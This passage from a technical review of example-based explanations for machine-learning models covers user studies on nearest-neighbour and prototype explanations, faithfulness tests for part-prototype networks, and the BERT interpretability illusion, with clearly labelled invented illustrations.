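| Weight | 46% | 54% |

The weighted average of the adjusted prices is $620,200, but the model predicts only $504,600 for the house. Part of the gap arises because the adjustments start from the two examples' actual prices, which are higher than the model's predictions for them ($554,400 and $630,000). Starting from those predictions would give $556,000, still about $51,000 above its prediction for the house, so the steps match the model only roughly in this example.

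To test how well the method does on average, Zhang and colleagues measured the absolute difference between the explanation's estimate and the model's prediction, using one to eight examples. Trace adjustments came closest to the model's predictions, partly because the researchers had fitted the traces to them. Linear adjustments came second. Trace adjustments also came closest to the actual prices and gave the narrowest spread of estimates.

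They then ran a study with 330 people, who saw between one and four examples and estimated the price of a house or the salary for a job. Participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value, and the researchers took its midpoint as the person's estimate. People with trace adjustments had smaller errors than those in the other three groups (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008). They also did better on a combined measure, which rewards a narrow range only if it is close to the true value. The other three groups didn't differ significantly from one another. People did better with two examples than with one, but errors rose again between three and four.

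Every group saw real examples along with the model's predictions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the adjustments well but doesn't show what the examples add to the prediction alone. A simpler explanation for the gain than better understanding is that the trace group could have copied the estimate they saw, which was usually closer to the true value. In preliminary interviews with 25 students, one who had linear adjustments described checking that the direction of the adjustments made sense and then following the software's price. Another stopped opening the detailed steps after a few cases. Adding a group that saw only the adjusted prices would test whether the steps matter.

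The interviews also showed that it was useful for the display to list the model's error on each cited example. One student saw that the model had undervalued every example and raised their own estimate to compensate. Zhang and colleagues describe a related result from *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, where seeing examples the model had got wrong led people to compare them with the case and override the model's answer. Displays of nearest neighbours usually give only the true labels, so people can't tell whether the model makes mistakes on similar inputs.

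### Trust and satisfaction

Better performance didn't lead to better ratings in either recent study. Ford and Keane found no significant difference in trust (p = 0.153) or satisfaction (p = 0.993) between typical examples and nearest neighbours. Participants rated both kinds of explanation as much more helpful when the model was right (4.3 to 4.4 out of 5) than when it was wrong (3.1 to 3.3). Typical examples helped most when the model was wrong, but in those cases participants rated them slightly lower than nearest neighbours. People may rate an explanation as helpful when it confirms an answer that looks right to them.

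In the study of house prices and salaries, participants gave all four methods similar ratings for ease of use. The researchers' summary table lists trace adjustments as more helpful, but the difference in the helpfulness of the examples was not significant at their threshold of 0.005 (p = 0.041). Some students found the steps overwhelming. Five real-estate professionals liked the one-change-at-a-time format, but one warned that the intermediate houses are hypothetical and have no market price.

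Ford and Keane see an advantage in the flat trust ratings, because people caught more mistakes without becoming more trusting of a system they couldn't check. These results agree with Buçinca and colleagues' study of meals, in which people's ratings didn't show which explanation helped them catch the AI's mistakes.

### Why the results disagree

The two ImageNet studies found opposite effects. In the 2021 study, people shown nearest neighbours were 3.6 points more accurate than people shown no explanations. In the 2022 study, they were 5.8 points less accurate (75.8% compared with 81.6%).

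In 2021, everyone judged the same classifier's answers on the same photographs. In 2022, each classifier had its own photographs and made its own mistakes, so the gap includes any difference in how easy the mistakes were to spot. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this. A nearest-neighbour classifier's mistakes are probably harder to spot, because it gives a wrong answer only when that class has many training images close to the case, so the neighbours it shows are almost always convincing. An ordinary ResNet can make a mistake even if no training image of the predicted class looks much like the case.

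The confidence scores also differed. ResNet-50's score was a probability, while the nearest-neighbour classifier's was the share of the 20 votes that went to its predicted class. The 2021 result is therefore better evidence about adding neighbours to an existing classifier, while the 2022 result is about replacing the classifier with one that can show its neighbours. The bird results have the same limitation, except for the comparison with the boxes hidden.

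Prior knowledge of a class made little difference to accuracy in a 2021 study, where participants said before each question whether they already knew the class. When shown neighbours, they were right on 56.4% of the dog breeds they knew and 57.8% of those they didn't. On ImageNet, the figures were 76.5% and 74.3%. People who know a breed's name may not be able to recognise it, but these figures suggest that the dog questions were hard mostly because the breeds look alike.

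Knowing about machine learning didn't seem to help either. Six researchers who saw neighbours for ImageNet photographs averaged 76.7%, close to the 76.1% for ordinary participants. Five others who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, and none of the researchers worked without an explanation. None of the image studies tested experts in the subject, such as dog judges or ornithologists.

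### Which studies measured faithfulness

| Study | How it chose the examples | Evidence of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and dogs, 2021 | Nearest in the last convolutional layer, within the predicted class | None for the neighbours |
| Objects and birds, 2022 | Nearest in the embedding, or ranked again by patches | The examples help to decide the answer |
| Kannada digits, 2025 | Most typical of the predicted digit | None |
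| Houses and salaries, 2026 | Similar in their attributes | Difference between the explanation's estimate and the model's prediction |

In 2021, the researchers chose the last convolutional layer because its nearest neighbours had helped people most in a pilot study. But a good image-search program that had never used ResNet-34 might have found equally helpful photographs of lorikeets. Without a test of faithfulness, a gain in accuracy shows that the pictures were useful, but not that they explained the model.

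The same study included a control for heatmaps that shows how to check this. One group saw heatmaps from a separate program that highlights the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier. Their accuracy on ImageNet was 72.1%, compared with 72.6% for Grad-CAM, so people gained no detectable benefit from the information about the classifier. The equivalent control for neighbours would retrieve them with a different network.

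The researchers also compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores for heatmaps, and the correlations were never above 0.22. Those scores measure whether a heatmap covers the object a person outlined, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The weak correlations therefore don't show that faithfulness is irrelevant to usefulness.

For Kannada digits, Ford and Keane interpret examples that are close to the typical image as agreeing with the network's internal representation of each digit. But the typical image is a median of pixels, so it would be the same for any network. The masks do depend on the network, and a randomization test could show how much they affect the choice of examples.

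The 2022 nearest-neighbour classifier has the best claim to faithfulness because its neighbours decide the answer, yet its users caught the fewest mistakes on birds. They saw at most five of the 20 neighbours, and none that had voted for another species. If 11 neighbours had voted for the flycatcher and nine for the correct species, the user would have seen five flycatchers and a confidence of 55%. Also showing the neighbours that disagreed would represent the vote more faithfully and might help users reject wrong answers.

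The house-price study measures the faithfulness of the final estimate, not of the choice of examples. A trace could start from almost any house and still end near the model's prediction, so a close match does not support the representation claim or the causal claim about the houses shown. The measure does test whether the explanation accounts for the differences between the example and the case, which the image studies did not test.

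## When a convincing example misrepresents the model

People judge a cited example by looking at it, so an example that looks right can give them a false idea of what the model does. The viewer may guess wrongly which shared feature matters, the model may measure similarity differently from people, or someone may have chosen the examples because they look good.

### Alike in what respect?

Suppose the skin classifier outputs "malignant" for a photograph of a dark mole with an irregular border and cites three photographs of dark, irregular lesions. All four photographs also contain a ruler, and the model matched the rulers, but the doctor concludes that it used the border. Nothing on the screen is false, because the lesions do look alike. The doctor was misled because she had to guess which similarity the model used.

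In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) measured how much similarity judgments depend on the respect in which images are compared. They showed people three computer-generated images at a time and asked which was the odd one out in a particular respect, such as colour, pose or background. They collected about a million answers on 24,342 sets of images. Two people who judged the same set in the same respect agreed 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. DreamSim, a program that gives each pair of images a single similarity score, matched a random person's answer only 50.5% of the time. A single score can't give the right answer for both colour and pose when those answers differ.

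Wang and colleagues also trained a model to compare images by a specified aspect and used it to search 1.7 million photographs. A photograph's nearest neighbours changed with the aspect specified, although the change is exaggerated because the researchers ranked images lower if they looked similar overall. A heading such as "Similar photographs" therefore leaves viewers to work out how the photographs are similar, which is most of the explanation.

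### Editing the shared feature

To find out which respect the model uses, an evaluator can edit one shared feature, as in the planted-shortcut tests, and watch the cited examples as well as the prediction:

1. Remove the ruler from the case and leave the lesion alone.
2. Record how much the probability of "malignant" changes.
3. Rank the training photographs again and record how far the original citations have moved.
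4. Restore the ruler, smooth the lesion's border instead, and repeat.

| After removing the ruler | Citations change | Citations stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Malignant" becomes much less likely | The ruler affected both the answer and the citations | The ruler affected the answer, but the citations don't reflect it |
| The probability barely changes | The ruler affected the citations but not the answer | There is no sign that the ruler affected either |

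As in the randomization test, the metric should receive the same label throughout, so that a changed label doesn't change the citations. Removing a ruler also leaves a patch of artificial skin, so a control edit that replaces an equally large area of plain skin helps show how much of the change comes from the editing.

The evaluator can also edit the cited photographs. If removing the ruler from a photograph lowers its score for the original case, the ruler was part of the match. But without a planted shortcut, the evaluator has to guess which features to edit and may miss the one that affects the match.

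### Part-prototype networks

Researchers have developed this check mainly for part-prototype networks, image classifiers that compare patches of the case with stored patches from training images. The best-known one, ProtoPNet, comes from *This Looks Like That* (2018). It first turns an image into a grid of vectors, one for each region. Each class has ten prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. For each prototype, the network finds the region at the smallest squared distance $d$ and computes the score

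$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 scores about 0.7, and one of 0.01 scores about 4.6. The last layer adds up the weighted scores for each class. During training, the software replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest training patch from its class, so that users have a picture to look at.

The prototypes therefore help decide the answer, as the neighbours do in a nearest-neighbour classifier. But the network compares vectors rather than the pixels the user sees, so a patch showing a white pelican's head could stand for the white neck, the orange beak or the beak's shape.

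Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, tested which visual characteristics made an image similar to a prototype. They trained a ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species, changed each image's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture, and measured how much each edit lowered that similarity. To make the five edits comparable, they adjusted the strength of each so that all five moved the network's internal representation by the same average distance.

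One prototype showed a webbed foot. Hue had the largest effect, although most people would expect the foot's shape to matter. The researchers checked this by looking at the images of other species that best matched the prototype, and these showed red feet without webbing.

The check has some weaknesses. Smoothing away texture can also alter an outline, so the five effects overlap. Nauta and colleagues reported that the scores from training and test images did not differ significantly, but the p-values they give are tiny, which would normally indicate a significant difference. They also measured only similarity scores, so their results don't show whether the edits changed the network's answers.

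Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, randomly changed the hue of bird photographs, kept the brightness the same, and measured the networks' answers. They compared PIP-Net, an existing part-prototype network, with their own LucidPPN, which has one branch for greyscale images and another that processes only the colour of each pixel.

| Accuracy on birds | Original photographs | Changed hue |
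|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| LucidPPN's greyscale branch alone | 80.3% | 80.3% |

Colour adds only 1.6 points to LucidPPN's accuracy on the original photographs, but changing the colour lowers that accuracy by 10.2 points. So a feature can have a large effect on a model's answers even when another model could do almost as well without it.

LucidPPN displays greyscale patches and colours separately, so users don't have to guess which of the two a match depends on. In a study, 60 people saw the evidence for a network's top two species and guessed which one it had chosen. They were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN's display and 60.0% with PIP-Net's. The 95% interval for the difference is about −1 to 17 points, but Pach and colleagues call the difference significant because they used a one-sided test. LucidPPN's display also showed where each part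 is on a drawing of a bird, which may account for some of the gain.

### Similar to the network, different to people

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued that people can understand a ProtoPNet only if two patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested both directions of this condition by altering photographs in ways that people can hardly see.

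First, they made the network match patches that look nothing alike. They started with a photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head correctly matched the bird's head, then changed the pixels by at most 8 levels out of 255 to lower the similarity at the head and raise it elsewhere. Afterwards, the bird's stomach matched the head prototype better than its head did, although the network still named the right species.

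To see how often this works, they took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each of the five strongest matches to an arbitrary place. They moved at least one of the five in 99.5% of the photographs for a network built on ResNet-18 and in 93.0% for one built on ResNet-34. The success rate for a single match may be lower. Training the networks on images with similar noise reduced the rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

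The second experiment was more realistic, because we can learn little about ordinary photographs from noise computed to mislead a network. Hoffmann and colleagues took a random half of the 200 species and saved their training images as heavily compressed JPEGs, which leaves faint artefacts. Something similar could happen with the skin classifier if two clinics used different camera settings and one treated more cancer patients.

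The researchers then took test images of the compressed species and compared each compressed version with the original. In the examples they show, similarity to the top prototype fell sharply without the artefacts, and the ranking of the prototypes changed. The user would see a bird's head matched to a bird's head both times. They report accuracy over the whole test set. The last two columns are for networks they trained by compressing each image with a probability of 50%.

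| Backbone | Half the species compressed in training: same compression in test | No compression in test | Random compression in training: half the species compressed in test | No compression in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

Removing the compression changed the test images of only half the species. If accuracy on the other half stayed at about 80%, accuracy on the changed half must have fallen to between 9% and 18%. The networks had learned to use compression as a sign of the species, and users couldn't tell this from the prototypes. Random compression in training fixed most of the accuracy problem and made the similarity scores less erratic, though not completely stable.

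*This Looks Like That* reports that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. That can be true even if Hoffmann and colleagues are right, because a prototype may match only albatross heads in one dataset and still respond to something in them that no person would use to recognise an albatross.

To check for this problem, an evaluator can change the image in ways people would not notice or would ignore, such as recompressing it or slightly changing its brightness, and compare the top five citations and the prediction before and after. If both change, the model relies on something invisible in the picture. If only the citations change, the explanation is unstable, and a viewer shouldn't conclude much from the particular photographs shown.

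### Repairs since 2021

ProtoPNet also draws a box around the patch of the case that matches the prototype. Pixels outside the box can affect the match too, although viewers naturally assume they don't, because each vector in the grid can depend on pixels far outside its own region. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) changed only the pixels outside the box and measured how much the match weakened or moved. In one of its examples, the similarity score fell by 75%. In the skin classifier, a box around the lesion therefore wouldn't rule out an effect of the ruler next to it.

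To fix this, Sacha and colleagues ran each training image through the network twice, masking everything outside the box the second time, and penalised any difference between the two similarity maps. This made the matches more robust in all four types of network they tested, but training took about 40% longer.

Other repairs try to make each prototype represent a single thing. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes showing several training examples for each prototype. This can rule out some interpretations, because a user who sees red feet of many shapes will probably stop thinking the prototype represents webbing. But it doesn't help if the examples share several features, and Pach and colleagues object that every patch still combines colour, shape and texture. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users who see more than one concept in a prototype's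 images sort those images into two groups, and the software splits the prototype. Users can sort only by differences they can see, so this wouldn't reveal the effect of compression.

Researchers usually measure progress with automatic scores. Consistency measures how reliably a prototype matches the same body part across images, and stability measures how well that match holds under random noise. *OPAL* (2026) reports 50.5 for consistency and 75.9 for stability on the bird photographs, compared with 28.3 and 56.7 for ProtoPNet. These gains are large, but a prototype that always matches the head may still respond to its colour, its shape or the compression artefacts on it.

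*Engram Memory Network* (2026) instead aims for prototypes that look more like the case. They scored 17.06% better on average than those of the best earlier method on LPIPS and DISTS, two automatic measures of visual similarity used because a study with people was not feasible. LPIPS is a rough substitute for human judgment. In Wang and colleagues' data, it matched a random person's answer only 46.2% of the time when the question named a respect in which to compare the images. A closer resemblance also makes an example more convincing, whether or not that resemblance affected the model's answer. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype networks, describes the gap between the networks' measures of similarity and people's judgments of it as unresolved.

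### Choosing the best-looking examples

Even a poor metric produces some convincing examples. Suppose a random training photograph of the predicted class convinces a viewer with probability 0.2. If someone draws $k$ photographs independently and shows the best one, the probability that it convinces is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^k$$

| Photographs to choose from | Probability that the best one convinces |
|---|---|
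| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.99 |

Suppose a paper shows four cases, each with one convincing citation. If the researchers didn't select the cases, random citations would produce such a figure about once in 600 attempts. If they picked each case from ten candidates, random citations would produce it 63% of the time. Trying ten relevance metrics and keeping the one whose examples look best also makes convincing examples more likely to appear by chance.

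Selection also hides real differences between metrics. Suppose a good metric's examples are convincing with probability 0.5 and random examples with probability 0.2, a gap of 30 points. If someone picks the best of ten for both, the gap shrinks to about 11 points. As in a user study, the evaluator should draw the cases at random, include random examples of the same class, show every case, and not tell the judges which examples are random.

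The ranking is also a form of selection, because it shows only the extreme end of the training set. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that this can make almost anything look meaningful. BERT's embedding of a sentence has 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron. A common way to find out what a neuron represents is to read the sentences that activate it most.

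The researchers did this for four datasets containing 624,712 sentences. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and started with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Anyone who looked at only one dataset would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron represents.

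Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or drawn at random. The researchers also ranked sentences along random directions, which combine all 768 numbers with random weights.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
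| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a convincing pattern is not evidence that a neuron has a special meaning. Across the four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest along any direction often come from the same cluster and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences come from a different cluster in each dataset. The annotators may have imagined some of the patterns, since one found about three times as many per set as another.

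The same could happen with cited examples. The skin classifier's top five photographs might all show hairy skin because the training data contain a cluster of such photographs near the case. Ranking photographs from another clinic would show whether those with hairy skin still come first. Although these photographs can't have caused the model's answer, the viewer can use them to test their idea of what the model treats as similar.

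People can also manipulate explanations on purpose, as *Birds look like cars* (2025) demonstrates for part-prototype networks.

### Sampling the whole ranking

Another way to test a pattern is to look further down the ranking. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by activation, counted 915 common words in each group, and checked whether each word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. By chance, 1.7% of neuron-word pairs would show such a trend in a single dataset. In fact, 23% to 30% did, and 1.9% showed one in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce across all four. So some neurons seem to track something general, but most trends found in one dataset don't hold in all four.

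An evaluator can do the same with training photographs. In this invented example, the skin classifier's training data include 2,500 photographs labeled malignant, and the metric has ranked all of them for the doctor's case.

| Position in the ranking | Irregular border | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 100% | 100% |
| First fifth | 72% | 80% |
| Second fifth | 70% | 14% |
| Third fifth | 69% | 4% |
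| Fourth fifth | 71% | 2% |
| Last fifth | 68% | 0% |

The top five photographs are equally consistent with the model matching the border and with it matching the ruler, but the rest of the ranking distinguishes these explanations. Irregular borders are about as common at the bottom as at the top, while almost none of the photographs at the bottom show a ruler. Since 70% of all the malignant photographs show an irregular border, five chosen at random would all show one about 17% of the time. They would all show a ruler about 0.03% of the time.

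A trend like this shows what the metric responds to, which may differ from what determines the model's answer. To find out whether the ruler affects the answer, the evaluator still has to remove it from the case and run the model again.

### Odd examples can be faithful

Viewers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a faithful example because it looks wrong. One prototype in Nauta and colleagues' study showed a bird with a red eye, and the network matched it strongly with black-eyed birds. Changing the hue had little effect on the similarity, and the matching birds all had dark and light stripes around the eye, so the matches were reasonable given what the network compared. Someone who thought the prototype stood for red eyes would take them for errors.

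In other cases, an odd example reveals a fault in the classifier. Suppose the skin classifier calls a small, pale mole malignant and cites a photograph of a large, dark lesion on someone's foot. The lesions look different, but both photographs contain a ruler. When the evaluator removes the ruler from the mole photograph, the probability of "malignant" drops from 0.93 to 0.31, and the foot photograph falls from first to 1,840th in the ranking. The citation was faithful because the classifier was using the ruler. Without this test, a doctor might conclude that the explanation is broken, or an automatic screen for absurd citations might remove the foot photograph before she sees it.

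If neither the probability nor the ranking had changed, the evaluator would still not know why the foot ranked first. The model might have matched some other feature, or the metric might be noisy. The evaluator could edit other features the two photographs share, such as the lighting, before deciding that the citation is meaningless.
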